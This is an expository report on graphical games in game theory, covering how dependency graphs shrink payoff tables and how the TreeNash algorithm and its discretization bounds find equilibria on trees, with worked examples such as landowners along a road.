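# Graphical games: payoffs on a dependency graph, and the problem of knowing the graph

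## Games with many players and the size of their payoff tables

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each decision-maker gets depends on the others' choices as well as their own, such as two petrol stations setting prices on the same road or thousands of commuters picking routes to work. A graphical game describes such a situation when it has many participants but each is affected by only a few of the others. It consists of a network that records who affects whom and a small table of outcomes for each participant. Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) proposed it in *Graphical Models for Game Theory* because the ordinary description grows so fast with the number of participants that nobody can write it out for a few dozen people.

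### Players, payoffs and the normal form

Each player in a game has a list of available actions and picks one without seeing what the others pick. A profile consists of one action for each player, and a payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes the result of a profile. Payoffs can reflect concern for others, so a player who cares about a friend's happiness has a higher payoff when the friend is happy.

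*Games in Normal Form* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2008) uses the Battle of the Sexes, a standard example in which a couple chooses between two films. The wife prefers the thriller and the husband the romance, but both would much rather go together than separately. In each cell below, the wife's payoff comes first.

| | Husband: thriller | Husband: romance |
|---|---|---|
| **Wife: thriller** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
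| **Wife: romance** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This table is the game's normal form, which lists every player's payoff at every profile. A game with two players and two actions each has four profiles, so its table holds eight numbers.

### Equilibrium, exact and approximate

A player may also choose at random, using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over that player's actions. The expected payoff is the average payoff across all profiles, weighted by each profile's probability. It is debatable whether people actually randomize. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also describe interpretations in which the probabilities represent the other players' uncertainty about the choice, or how often each action occurs when the game is played many times.

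A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. The film game has two pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. If both go to the thriller, the wife's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if she left alone, and the husband's from 1 to 0 if he did, so neither gains by leaving. The same reasoning applies when both go to the romance.

The game has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Suppose the husband picks the thriller with probability p. The wife then expects 2p from the thriller and 1 − p from the romance. She will randomise only if these are equal, since otherwise she would always pick the better film, so p must be 1/3. By the same calculation, she must pick the thriller with probability 2/3. The couple then end up in different cinemas with probability 5/9, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less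 than either would get by giving in to the other.

Some games have no pure equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, two people each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. The loser would always rather have shown the other face, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize. He also gave a three-player game whose payoffs are all rational numbers but whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. Kearns and colleagues conclude that a procedure that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the payoffs cannot, in general, find an exact equilibrium, so with three or more players some approximation is probably unavoidable.

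Regret is the usual measure of how closely a set of strategies, one for each player, approximates an equilibrium. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, define a player's regret as the most that player could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs, and the regret of the set as the largest of these gains. If the wife goes to the romance and the husband to the thriller, each gets nothing and could have had 2 by switching alone, so the regret is 2. If she goes to the thriller and he goes to the romance, it is 1. Checking single actions is enough to find a player's regret, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of its actions' payoffs and cannot exceed the highest of them. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies with regret at most ε, and an exact equilibrium has regret zero.

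Regret is measured in the same units as the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff in a game by 100 also multiplies the regret by 100, although it gives no player a reason to behave differently. A value of ε is therefore meaningful only relative to the range of the payoffs, which is why Kearns and colleagues assume that no payoff exceeds 1 in absolute value.

Players with low regret can also be far from any exact equilibrium. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives an example in which one player chooses up or down and the other chooses left or right. With ε set to 0.1, the payoffs are as follows.

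| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1.05, 1 | 500, 500 |

When the players choose up and left, the first could gain 0.05 by moving down and the second would lose by moving right. The regret is 0.05, which is within the limit. Yet the only Nash equilibrium is down and right, where each gets 500. The definition covers only what one player gains by moving alone, not the other player's incentive to move afterwards. An algorithm guaranteed to find an ε-Nash equilibrium therefore ensures that no player can gain much by moving alone, but it doesn't guarantee anything about how good the outcome is.

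In a correlated equilibrium, players need not randomise independently. A mediator draws a whole profile from a probability distribution and privately recommends to each player their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from their recommended action when the others follow theirs. In the film game, the couple could toss a fair coin and both go to the thriller on heads and the romance on tails. Neither gains by going to the other film instead, and each expects 1.5, against 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Independent mixed strategies cannot reproduce this, because two people who randomise separately between the films will sometimes end up apart. Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent.

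### What the table costs

A game with n players, each with m actions, has m^n action profiles. The normal form lists a payoff for each player at every profile, so it needs n·m^n numbers. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives this count for normal-form games.

| Players | Two actions each | Three actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 24 | 81 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 590,490 |
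| 20 | about 21 million | about 70 billion |
| 30 | about 32 billion | about 6 × 10^15 |

Each new player with two actions slightly more than doubles the payoff table, so faster computers don't help for long. Someone also has to supply the payoffs before any computation can start. At one payoff per second, a modeller would need about a thousand years to fill in the table for 30 players with two actions each, and nearly all of the entries would concern combinations of choices that never occur. Storing that table takes about 258 gigabytes at eight bytes per number, and the table for 40 players takes about 350 terabytes.

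Then there is the arithmetic. Write u_i(a) for player i's payoff at profile a, and s_j(a_j) for the probability that player j chooses the action a_j that the profile assigns to them. Player i's expected payoff is

expected payoff of i = sum over all profiles a of u_i(a) · s_1(a_1) · s_2(a_2) · … · s_n(a_n).

The sum has up to m^n terms. With 30 players and two actions each, computing one expected payoff for one player means adding more than a billion products. Checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium requires the expected payoff of every action of every player, which uses each of the table's 32 billion entries once. Algorithms that search for an equilibrium repeat this kind of calculation many times, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown call it a bottleneck step in several of the practical ones. The strategies themselves take only 30 probabilities to describe.

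The number of profiles also makes correlated equilibria hard to compute directly. The standard method is to solve a system of linear inequalities with one unknown for each profile, the probability that the mediator draws it. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, points out that when a game has a short description, the number of profiles can be exponential in the length of that description, so solving the system directly is no longer fast. Even listing the probability of every profile can be infeasible.

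Computer scientists usually measure running time relative to the length of the input. By that standard the long sum is quick, since it takes time proportional to the size of the table. Shoham and Leyton-Brown observe that the difficulty appears only when someone finds a shorter description of the game, which shrinks the input but not the sum. Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat, in *Action-Graph Games*, illustrate why compression alone doesn't help with a deliberately impractical scheme that gives every game of interest a short identification number. Nobody can calculate anything from that number without first unpacking the full table. A useful description has to be short and also let an algorithm skip most of the sum.

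Such descriptions exist because the large games people care about are rarely arbitrary. People explain poker with a page of rules, for example, rather than with its normal form. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this structure is partly why people can reason about large games, since they think in terms of simple relationships rather than large lookup tables. In experiments that exploited regularities in the payoffs, Jiang and colleagues found a Nash equilibrium of a game with 20 players and 13 actions each in 14.3 minutes. The normal form of that game has 20·13^20 entries, or about 3.8 × 10^23.

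### Graphs

Graphical games use the fact that many players have no direct effect on one another, and a graph is a natural way to record this. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines between some of them, called edges. An undirected edge represents a relation that runs both ways, such as two shops competing for the same customers. A directed edge is an arrow that represents a one-way relation. If a factory pollutes a river and harms a fishery downstream, but nothing the fishery does affects the factory, the arrow runs only from the factory to the fishery.

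The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. When the edges are arrows, the number pointing into a vertex is its in-degree. A path is a route along edges that visits no vertex twice, and a cycle is a route that returns to its starting point without repeating any other vertex or any edge. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, such as an organisation chart, so exactly one path links any two of its vertices. A complete graph has an edge between every pair of vertices.

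Trees are easy to compute on because removing any internal vertex splits the tree into separate pieces, which an algorithm can handle independently. Treewidth is a whole number that measures how far a graph is from being this easy to split. The definition covers the graph with overlapping groups of vertices, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. The two ends of every edge must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain any given vertex must form a connected part of the arrangement. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. Subtracting one gives trees a treewidth of 1, because a tree can be arranged with one bag for each edge, and each of those bags has two vertices.

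Consider a ladder lying on its side, with a vertex wherever a rung meets a rail. Each pair of neighbouring rungs closes a cycle, so the ladder is not a tree, but it can be covered by a sequence of bags of three vertices. The first bag holds both ends of the first rung and the top of the second. The next drops the top of the first rung and adds the bottom of the second, and the pattern continues to the far end. Every edge falls inside some bag, and no bag holds more than three vertices, so the ladder has treewidth 2 however long it is. The treewidth of a square grid grows with the length of its side. A 10 by 10 grid has treewidth 10 and a 100 by 100 grid has treewidth 100, because any sweep across the grid has to hold roughly a full row of vertices at a time.

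A graph can have low degree and high treewidth, or the reverse. Every vertex in a square grid has degree at most 4, but the grid's treewidth grows with its side length. A star with 29 spokes is a tree, so its treewidth is 1, but its centre has degree 29. In a graphical game, the payoff tables grow with degree, and treewidth strongly affects how hard some of the computation is.

Kearns and colleagues had in mind several settings where only a few others affect each player. A salesperson competes with those in neighbouring regions, a junior employee deals mostly with an immediate supervisor, and a computer on a network shares its load with the machines connected to it. A graphical game gives each player a payoff table indexed only by their own action and the actions of the few who affect them. With three players and three actions each, if each player's payoff depends on just one other person,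 the tables need 27 numbers in total instead of 81. The rest of this report covers such games and the question of how anyone comes to know which few others affect each player, which is harder than these examples suggest.

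## Describing payoffs with a dependency graph

Kearns and colleagues define a graphical game as an undirected graph with a vertex for each player, plus a local payoff table for each player. The table lists the player's payoff for every combination of actions by the player and their neighbours, the players who share an edge with them. Kearns and colleagues also count each player as their own neighbour. It is simpler to count only the others, so that a player with three neighbours has a table covering four players' actions.

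### Local payoff tables

Let N(i) be the set of player i's neighbours. In the normal form, i's payoff u_i(a) could depend on every action in the profile a. In a graphical game it equals U_i(a_i, a_N(i)), where U_i is i's local table, a_i is i's own action and a_N(i) lists the neighbours' actions. If each of the n players has m actions and at most d neighbours, each table has at most m^(d+1) entries, so the tables together hold at most n·m^(d+1) numbers, compared with n·m^n in the normal form.

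With 30 players, two actions each and at most three neighbours per player, a graphical game takes at most 480 numbers to describe, instead of about 32 billion. Adding a player with three neighbours adds a table of 16 numbers, provided the new player doesn't become an extra neighbour for anyone else.

The local tables also shorten the sum over all profiles that gives player i's expected payoff. Group together the profiles in which i and the neighbours act the same way. The payoff is constant within a group, and the probabilities of what everyone else does add up to 1, so each group reduces to a single term:

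expected payoff of i = sum over the actions of i and N(i) of U_i(a_i, a_N(i)) · s_i(a_i) · (the product of s_j(a_j) over the neighbours j).

For a player with three neighbours and two actions each, the sum has 16 terms instead of more than a billion. Checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium of the 30-player game uses each of the 480 numbers once. Finding an equilibrium is harder, and how much harder depends on the shape of the graph. It helps that a player's best response depends only on what the neighbours do, as Jiang and Safari (2010) note in *Pure Nash Equilibria*.

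Any game can be written this way. Kearns and colleagues point out that one can take the complete graph and use the original payoff tables as the local ones. Everyone then has n − 1 neighbours, and the formula gives n·m^n again. The graph changes only the description of the game, so Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium. The description gets shorter only when edges are missing, because each player's table shrinks by a factor of m for every other player who is not a neighbour. A single player with many neighbours can therefore make the description long. If every player has two actions, a player with 29 neighbours needs a table of more than a billion entries, even if everyone else has only one neighbour.

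Two closely related formats appeared at about the same time, and Kearns and colleagues cite both. They cover games in which people move in turn and see some of what happened earlier, whereas in a graphical game everyone moves at once. *Game Networks* (La Mura 2013, first published in 2000) illustrates one of these formats with a standard game about a bully in a pub. Chance makes the first player strong or weak. That player orders beer or quiche, and the bully, who sees the order but not the strength, decides whether to start a fight. There are eight outcomes with two payoffs each, so a full list has 16 numbers. La Mura needs only eight, because a strong player prefers beer whether or not a fight follows, and the bully cares about the other player's strength only if he fights.

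Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, split each player's payoff into parts and draw arrows into each part from the decisions and chance events that affect it. In one of their examples, landowners along a road under construction each decide what to build when the road reaches their plot. Vickrey and Koller, in *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Solving Graphical Games*, changed this example so that all the owners decide at once, which makes it a graphical game.

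### Plots along a road

Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, introduce graphical games with an example in which landowners choose simultaneously what to build. A road runs north to south with L plots on each side, and each of the 2L owners builds a factory, a housing development or a shopping mall. An owner's payoff depends on what they build and on what their neighbors build to the north, to the south and directly across the road. For example, an owner would not want to build homes next to a factory.

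Each owner has three actions and at most three neighbours, so a local table has at most 3^4 = 81 entries. The four owners at the ends of the road have only two neighbours and need 27 entries each, so the local tables for all 20 owners contain 16·81 + 4·27 = 1,404 numbers. The normal form needs 20·3^20, or about 70 billion. Doubling the length of the road raises the total for the local tables to 3,024 and the total for the normal form to about 5 × 10^20. The graph is the ladder described earlier, with a rung wherever two plots face each other, so its treewidth is 2.

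Suppose owners can build only houses or a factory, so that a local table is small enough to print. The owner at the northern end of the west side has two neighbours, one across the road and one to the south. The payoffs below are invented.

| Across the road | To the south | Payoff from houses | Payoff from a factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | Houses | 4 | 2 |
| Houses | Factory | 1 | 2 |
| Factory | Houses | 1 | 2 |
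| Factory | Factory | 0 | 2 |

These eight numbers fully describe this owner's payoffs. The owner should build houses if neither neighbour builds a factory, and a factory otherwise. On a road with 20 owners and these two actions, the normal form gives the same owner 2^20 entries, about a million. Each entry of the small table appears 131,072 times, once for every combination of choices by the 17 owners who don't affect this owner's payoff.

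### Which edges belong in the graph

So far the graph has been given as part of the game, but more than one graph can fit the same game, since unnecessary edges only make the tables longer. The payoffs determine a graph with no unnecessary edges. It has an edge from j to i if there are two profiles that differ only in j's action and give i different payoffs. In the table above, the first two rows differ only in what the southern owner builds, and the northern owner's payoff from houses falls from 4 to 1, so an edge runs from the southern owner to the northern one. One such pair is enough, even though the southern owner's choice makes no difference to the northern owner's payoff from a factory.

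The graph drawn by this rule is the dependency graph, and it is the smallest graph that fits the game. If i and all of i's neighbours act the same way in two profiles, we can turn one profile into the other by changing one non-neighbour's action at a time. By definition, none of these changes affects i's payoff, so both profiles give i the same payoff. A table indexed by the actions of i and the neighbours is therefore sufficient. No smaller graph fits because, for each edge from j to i, there are two profiles that differ only in j's action and give i different payoffs. Without that edge, the table would have a single entry for both profiles, so it would be wrong for at least one. Every graph that fits the game must therefore contain every edge of the dependency graph.

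An edge can represent a dependence that appears in only one combination of the other players' choices. Suppose a contract takes effect only if all ten partners sign it, and each partner's payoff depends on whether it takes effect. One partner's signature matters only if the other nine have all signed, which is one of the 512 possible combinations of their choices. The dependency graph still has edges in both directions between every two partners.

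The edges here are directed, unlike those in the original definition. An undirected graph has to join two players whenever either affects the other, and it then treats each as the other's neighbour. Vickrey and Koller give an example in which this makes the tables larger than necessary. If the wind on the road always blows from east to west, the owners on the west side care what is built across the road, but the owners on the east side don't. With 20 owners and three actions each, the directed tables hold 936 numbers. The undirected tables still hold 1,404, because each eastern owner's table repeats its contents for every choice by the owner opposite.

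The difference can be far larger. Suppose a factory is upstream of 29 fisheries that don't affect one another, and each player has two actions. The factory's payoff depends only on its own action, so it needs two numbers, and each fishery needs four, for a total of 118. In an undirected graph, the factory is a neighbour of all 29 fisheries, so its payoff table grows to 2^30 entries, more than a billion. Jiang and Safari use directed graphs because they are more general, since an undirected edge is equivalent to a pair of arrows. In the directed version, d is the largest in-degree.

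### Influence without an edge

Two players can affect each other's behaviour even if no edge joins them. Suppose ten plots lie in a row with payoffs like those above. Houses pay 4 with no factory next door, 1 with one and 0 with two, and a factory always pays 2. If everyone builds houses, everyone gets 4 and nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Now suppose the first owner's land is unfit for housing, so that a factory is the better choice there whatever anyone else does. The second owner then has a factory next door and can get at most 1 from houses, so a factory is better there too. The same argument applies to each owner in turn, and the only remaining equilibrium is ten factories. The change to the first owner's land has changed what the tenth owner builds, though the tenth owner's payoff depends only on their own choice and the ninth owner's. Kearns and colleagues describe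 this as actions having global impact through the propagation of local influences.

The graph shows whose actions affect whose payoffs, not whose actions are statistically related. Kearns and colleagues draw an analogy with Bayesian networks, which use a graph to describe the probabilities of many related events, and Ortiz (2018), in *Graphical Potential Games*, compares graphical games with another such model, the Markov random field. In a Markov random field, once the values of a variable's neighbours are known, no other variable carries further information about it. A missing edge in a graphical game means instead that one player's action does not affect another's payoff. In Matching Pennies, each player's payoff depends on the other's coin, so there is an edge in both directions, yet the two coins are statistically independent at equilibrium. Owners at opposite ends of the road might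 both build factories because they read the same economic forecast, although neither affects the other's payoff.

A player can use information that doesn't affect his payoff. The bully's payoff depends on whether he fights and on whether his opponent is strong, but not on what the opponent drank. He watches the order because it may reveal the opponent's strength. La Mura therefore uses arrows for what a player can observe before deciding and undirected lines for what affects payoffs.

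A communication network can also differ from the dependency graph. Vickrey and Koller propose methods for players to find an approximate equilibrium by exchanging messages. If the graph is a tree, each player needs to talk only to neighbours. On other graphs, some players may have to exchange messages even though they don't affect each other directly.

### Payoffs that don't affect choices

The definition of an edge covers every effect on a player's payoff, including effects that give the player no reason to do anything differently. Suppose each shopping mall on the road raises the value of every other plot by the same amount, whatever its owner has built. Owner i's new payoff is

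u_i(a) + g(a_−i),

where a_−i stands for the actions of everyone except i, and g is the total gain from other people's malls. Now compare two actions, x and y, that i could take while the others' actions stay the same. The gain g appears in both payoffs and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference between x and y is exactly what it was before, so i's best responses are unchanged, and so is the set of equilibria.

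However, every owner's choice now affects every other owner's payoff, so the dependency graph is complete, and the local tables for 20 owners grow from 1,404 numbers to about 70 billion. Ortiz calls two games payoff-difference equivalent when every such difference is the same in both, and notes that each player's regret is then also the same in both for any fixed strategies. The two games therefore have the same approximate equilibria as well as the same exact ones.

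We can remove these edges by picking a reference action for i, such as building a factory, and subtracting from each of i's payoffs what i would have got from a factory while everyone else did the same as before. The gain from other people's malls drops out, and the remaining table depends only on players who can change the difference in payoff between two of i's actions. On the road, these are at most the original three neighbours. This smaller graph is enough to compute equilibria but not to judge them, because it leaves out what the owners gain from each other's malls. Two equilibria that look equally good after the subtraction may leave the owners with very different payoffs.

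Koller and Milch separate payoffs from decisions in another way. In their main example, Alice considers poisoning a tree in Bob's garden that blocks her view. Bob can't see whether she has done it, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he decides whether to pay for a tree doctor. Alice's action affects Bob's payoff, because poison may kill his tree. But once Bob knows whether the tree is sick, its chance of survival doesn't depend on the cause, so he can choose well without knowing how likely Alice was to poison it. Alice has to predict whether Bob will call the doctor to judge whether poisoning is worthwhile. In Koller and Milch's terms, her decision strategically relies on his, but not the reverse. They draw a separate graph of this relation and use it to split a large game into smaller ones that can be solved in sequence.

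### Short descriptions of games with complete graphs

Payoffs can also have structure that a graph of players does not show. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is a sum of two-player payoffs, one for each neighbour. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of three people playing rock-paper-scissors, where each person picks a single sign and plays it against both of the others. Everyone affects everyone, so the local tables are as large as the normal form and hold 81 numbers. But each pair plays a two-player game in which one person's gain is the other's loss, so nine numbers describe each pair and 27 describe the whole game. When gains and losses don't cancel in this way, a polymatrix game in which all 20 players interact, with three actions each, takes 20·19·9 = 3,420 numbers, compared with about 70 billion for the local tables of the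 complete graph.

The houses in the earlier table don't fit this pattern, because their payoffs aren't sums of separate effects. One factory next door lowers a house's value by 3, and a second lowers it by only 1 more, so the harm from one neighbour depends on what the other has done. Ortiz also describes a generalisation, hypergraphical games, in which the payoff is a sum over groups of players instead of pairs. A group of three could include the northern owner and both neighbours.

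In other games, a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are, as when a driver's delay depends on the number of cars on the road. Garrido-Merchán calls these anonymous games. With 20 players and three actions, the other 19 players can be divided among the actions in 210 ways. Describing one player's payoffs therefore takes 3·210 = 630 numbers, and describing the whole game takes at most 12,600. The dependency graph is usually complete, since any player who switches actions changes the counts that the others' payoffs depend on.

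Bhat and Leyton-Brown (2012, first version 2004), in *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games*, combine counting with a different kind of graph. The vertices are actions instead of players, and an arrow runs from one action to another if the number of players choosing the first affects the payoff of those who choose the second. Their example is a beach with four places where ice cream vendors can set up, some selling chocolate and some vanilla. Rivals selling the same flavour in the same or adjacent places hurt a vendor's business, while nearby sellers of the other flavour help it.

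Suppose there is only one flavour and there are 20 vendors. Although a vendor at the northern end isn't affected by anyone at the southern end, any vendor could have set up next to any other, so each vendor's action can change every other vendor's payoff and the dependency graph is complete. The local tables would hold 20·4^20 numbers, or about 22 trillion. The graph of actions has only four vertices however many vendors there are. A vendor at either end of the beach needs to know only how many of the other 19 are in the same place and how many are in the adjacent one, which gives 210 possibilities. A vendor in one of the two middle places needs the counts for the same place and both adjacent ones, which gives 1,540 possibilities. Since all the vendors are alike, the whole game takes 2·210 + 2·1,540 = 3,500 numbers.

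Action-graph games can represent any graphical game without taking more space. Each player gets a separate set of vertices, one for each action, and an edge between two players becomes a set of arrows from all the actions of one to all the actions of the other. Jiang and colleagues show that action-graph games can also compactly represent every game that is compact as a polymatrix or anonymous game, as well as some games for which all of those formats need exponential space.

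## Finding an equilibrium when the graph is a tree

Checking whether a player is best responding takes only the m^(d+1) entries of that player's local table. Every method in this section uses that saving, but it doesn't reduce the number of strategy combinations to check. Even if 30 players with two actions each could choose only probabilities that are multiples of 0.01, there would be more than 10^60 combinations. A tree allows a second saving, because once we fix one player's strategy, the choices in one branch around that player don't affect anyone in another.

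If influence ran only one way along each edge, even this would be unnecessary. Some player would be unaffected by the others and could choose first, and the rest could then respond in order. Littman, Kearns and Singh call this case trivial in *An Efficient, Exact Algorithm for Solving Tree-Structured Graphical Games*. The edges in this section therefore run both ways.

### Passing tables from the leaves to the root

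Kearns and colleagues named their algorithm TreeNash. It is easiest to describe when each player has two actions, because a mixed strategy is then a single number, the probability of the first action. Any player can serve as the root. Every other player's parent is the one neighbour closer to the root, and a player's remaining neighbours are their children. A player without children is a leaf. A player's branch consists of the player and everyone whose route to the root passes through that player.

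Suppose U has parent V, and let u and v be their strategies. The algorithm builds a table T(v, u) for the edge between them. The entry is 1 if, when V plays v, the players in U's branch can choose strategies such that U plays u and nobody in the branch gains by changing alone. Otherwise it is 0. At this point the algorithm only assumes that V plays v, and V may turn out to have no reason to do so.

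The algorithm works as follows.

1. A leaf U has no neighbour except V, so T(v, u) is 1 exactly when u is a best response to v.
2. Take a player V with parent W whose children U_1, …, U_k all have finished tables. For each pair (w, v), search for strategies u_1, …, u_k such that T(v, u_i) is 1 for every child and v is a best response to w and u_1, …, u_k together. If there are any, set T(w, v) to 1 and keep the list u_1, …, u_k, which Kearns and colleagues call a witness.
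3. The root Z has no parent, so its table T(z) has a single index. The entry is 1 if some witness makes z a best response.
4. Choose any z with T(z) = 1 and any witness for it, which gives a strategy for each of the root's children. Each child's strategy and its parent's strategy together pick out an entry in the child's table, and a witness for that entry gives strategies for the next players out. Continue to the leaves.

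The second step can check the children's tables separately because the children's branches affect each other only through V. If V plays v, any acceptable behaviour in one branch is compatible with any acceptable behaviour in another, provided that v is a best response to the combined strategies of all V's neighbours.

Every set of strategies that the fourth step produces is a Nash equilibrium, since the search has already checked each player's best response against all of that player's neighbours. With the right choices, the fourth step can also produce any equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody in U's branch gains by changing alone, given what V plays, so the entry for U's and V's strategies is 1 and the strategies of U's children are a witness for it. The same is true at every edge, so the tables represent all the equilibria. Nash's theorem guarantees that the root's table contains at least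 one 1.

### A chain of three players

In the chain A–B–C, C is the root, and the players choose their first action with probabilities a, b and c respectively. A and C each get 1 for matching B. B gets 1 for differing from A and ½ for matching C.

A is a leaf. Its first action gives it an expected payoff of b, and its second gives 1 − b. So T(b, a) is 1 when b < ½ and a = 0, when b > ½ and a = 1, and when b = ½ for any a.

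B's expected payoff is (1 − a) + c/2 from the first action and a + (1 − c)/2 from the second. The first payoff minus the second is ½ − 2a + c. B will choose b = 1 if this difference is positive and b = 0 if it is negative, and will randomise only if it is zero. We search for witnesses by going through the possible values of b.

| b | Values of a in A's table | First minus second for B | Does b suit B? |
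|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ½ + c, positive | No, B prefers the first action |
| Between 0 and ½ | 0 | ½ + c, positive | No, B prefers the first action |
| ½ | Any | ½ − 2a + c | Yes, if a = ¼ + c/2 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 1 | c − 3/2, negative | No, B prefers the second action |
| 1 | 1 | c − 3/2, negative | No, B prefers the second action |

For every c, ¼ + c/2 lies between ¼ and ¾, so it is a valid probability. So T(c, b) is 1 exactly when b = ½, with the witness a = ¼ + c/2.

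At the root, C faces b = ½ and expects a payoff of ½ from either action, so every c is a best response and T(c) = 1 for every c. Each choice of c gives an equilibrium with b = ½ and a = ¼ + c/2. For example, (a, b, c) is (¼, ½, 0) when c = 0 and (¾, ½, 1) when c = 1.

The equilibria form a line, and A's strategy changes with C's although there is no edge between them. B is willing to randomise only if A plays ¼ + c/2, but A has no reason of their own to prefer that value, since any strategy gives A the same payoff when b is ½. At every point on the line, the payoffs are ½ for A, ¾ for B and ½ for C.

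### Rounding strategies to a grid

This calculation worked because a few cases covered the infinitely many possible strategies. To handle any tree by computer, Kearns and colleagues restrict each player's probabilities to multiples of a small step τ, so that every table becomes a finite grid. An exact equilibrium usually falls between the grid points, so the algorithm accepts any strategy whose payoff is within ε of the best response's. The step τ must be small enough for the grid to contain an ε-Nash equilibrium.

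Their argument bounds the damage from rounding. With two actions, a player's expected payoff is a sum of at most 2^(d+1) terms, each of which multiplies d + 1 probabilities by a payoff no larger than 1 in absolute value. If every probability moves by at most τ, each product changes by at most 2(d+1)·log₂(d+1)·τ. Adding this over all the terms bounds the change in the expected payoff. After rounding an equilibrium, a player's payoff may have fallen by that much and the payoff from the best alternative may have risen by as much, so the regret is at most twice the bound. It is therefore enough to take

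τ = ε / (2^(d+3) · (d+1) · log₂(d+1)).

The grid spacing doesn't depend on the number of players, because a player's expected payoff depends only on their own strategy and their neighbours' strategies. A tree of a thousand players can use the same grid as a tree of ten if the maximum number of neighbours is no larger. Kearns and colleagues also show that, with this grid, the tables contain an ε-Nash equilibrium close to every exact one. For a fixed grid and maximum number of neighbours, the work grows in proportion to the number of players.

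The constant is large, however. With three neighbours per player and ε = 0.1, the formula gives τ = 0.1/512, so each strategy can take 5,121 values and each table has about 26 million entries. Filling in the table of a player with two children means trying every combination of four strategies, about 7 × 10^14 in total. At a billion combinations per second, this takes about eight days for one player.

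A grid coarser than the formula requires is often good enough. The algorithm tests every player's strategy against the neighbours' strategies, so any profile it returns has regret at most ε, however coarse the grid. The formula only guarantees that the algorithm will find such a profile. In the chain above, a grid with the three values 0, ½ and 1 already contains the exact equilibrium (½, ½, ½). Kearns and colleagues illustrate their method on a tree of eight players with τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, a grid at least 30 times coarser than the formula requires.

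*On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (Ortiz, 2014) shows that the formula also greatly overestimates the error. It adds up the worst possible error in each of the 2^(d+1) terms, although those errors can't all be at their worst together. A player's expected payoff is linear in each probability, so with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, moving one probability by τ changes the expected payoff by at most τ. Moving all d + 1 probabilities changes it by at most (d+1)τ, and the regret after rounding is at most 2(d+1)τ. With three neighbours, this is 8τ instead of 512τ.

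Ortiz's general result covers any number of actions. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 2md/ε steps, rounded up, is enough, where m is the number of actions. For each player, d need only count the neighbours of that player's own neighbours, so players in sparse parts of the graph can use coarser grids. The example now needs 120 steps instead of 5,120. Each table has 14,641 entries, and the search that took eight days now involves about 214 million combinations, which the same computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

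The finer analysis also changes how the running time depends on neighbourhood size. Kearns and colleagues call their algorithm polynomial in the size of the game, but that is right only if the number of neighbours is bounded. With k = d + 1 and ε fixed, Ortiz puts the dependence on k at 2^(k²), while a local table has only 2^k entries. The smaller grid reduces this dependence to about k^k, which for a neighbourhood of ten players is 10^10 instead of about 10^30. Ortiz first recorded the bound in an unpublished 2002 note, and Daskalakis and Papadimitriou rediscovered it about five years later.

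Even k^k is too large when a player has many neighbours. In a polymatrix game on a star with 29 spokes and two actions, 116 numbers describe the centre's payoffs, but TreeNash would have to consider every combination of the 29 spokes' strategies. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (Ortiz and Irfan, 2016) avoids this by rounding payoffs as well as probabilities. Since the centre's payoff is a sum over the spokes, the algorithm can add them one at a time and store only the rounded running totals, not the combinations of strategies that produced them. For a bounded number of actions, the running time is then polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game, with no exponential dependence on the number of neighbours.

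### Exact tables

Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg, in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, give two reasons why an approximate equilibrium may not be good enough. In a large population, it is hard to choose an ε that will satisfy everyone, since a few players may respond to very small gains. Approximate equilibria are also a poor benchmark for what self-interested players would achieve, since their payoffs can be far from those in any exact equilibrium.

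Kearns and colleagues showed that TreeNash can be made exact when players have two actions. The places where a table equals 1 always form a finite set of rectangles, counting line segments and points as rectangles. In A's table in the chain above, for example, they form three segments. To see why this continues up the tree, suppose V plays some v strictly between 0 and 1. Then V must be indifferent between the two actions, so every other v is a best response too. So if the children's tables allow the same strategies throughout an interval of values of v, the same values of w work for the whole interval. Because the difference between V's payoffs is linear in each neighbour's probability, those values of w form at most two intervals for any choice of one interval per child. Each of these intervals, combined with the interval of v, gives a rectangle.

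A second chain A–B–C produces a less simple table. A again gets 1 for matching B, but B now gets ½ for matching A and 1 for matching C. C wants to differ from B, and gets 3 for playing the first action against B's second and 1 for playing the second against B's first. For B, the first action's payoff minus the second's is a + 2c − 3/2. Working through the values of b as before gives a table T(c, b) made of five segments:

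- b = 0, for c from 0 to ¾
- c = ¾, for b from 0 to ½
- b = ½, for c from ¼ to ¾
- c = ¼, for b from ½ to 1
- b = 1, for c from ¼ to 1.

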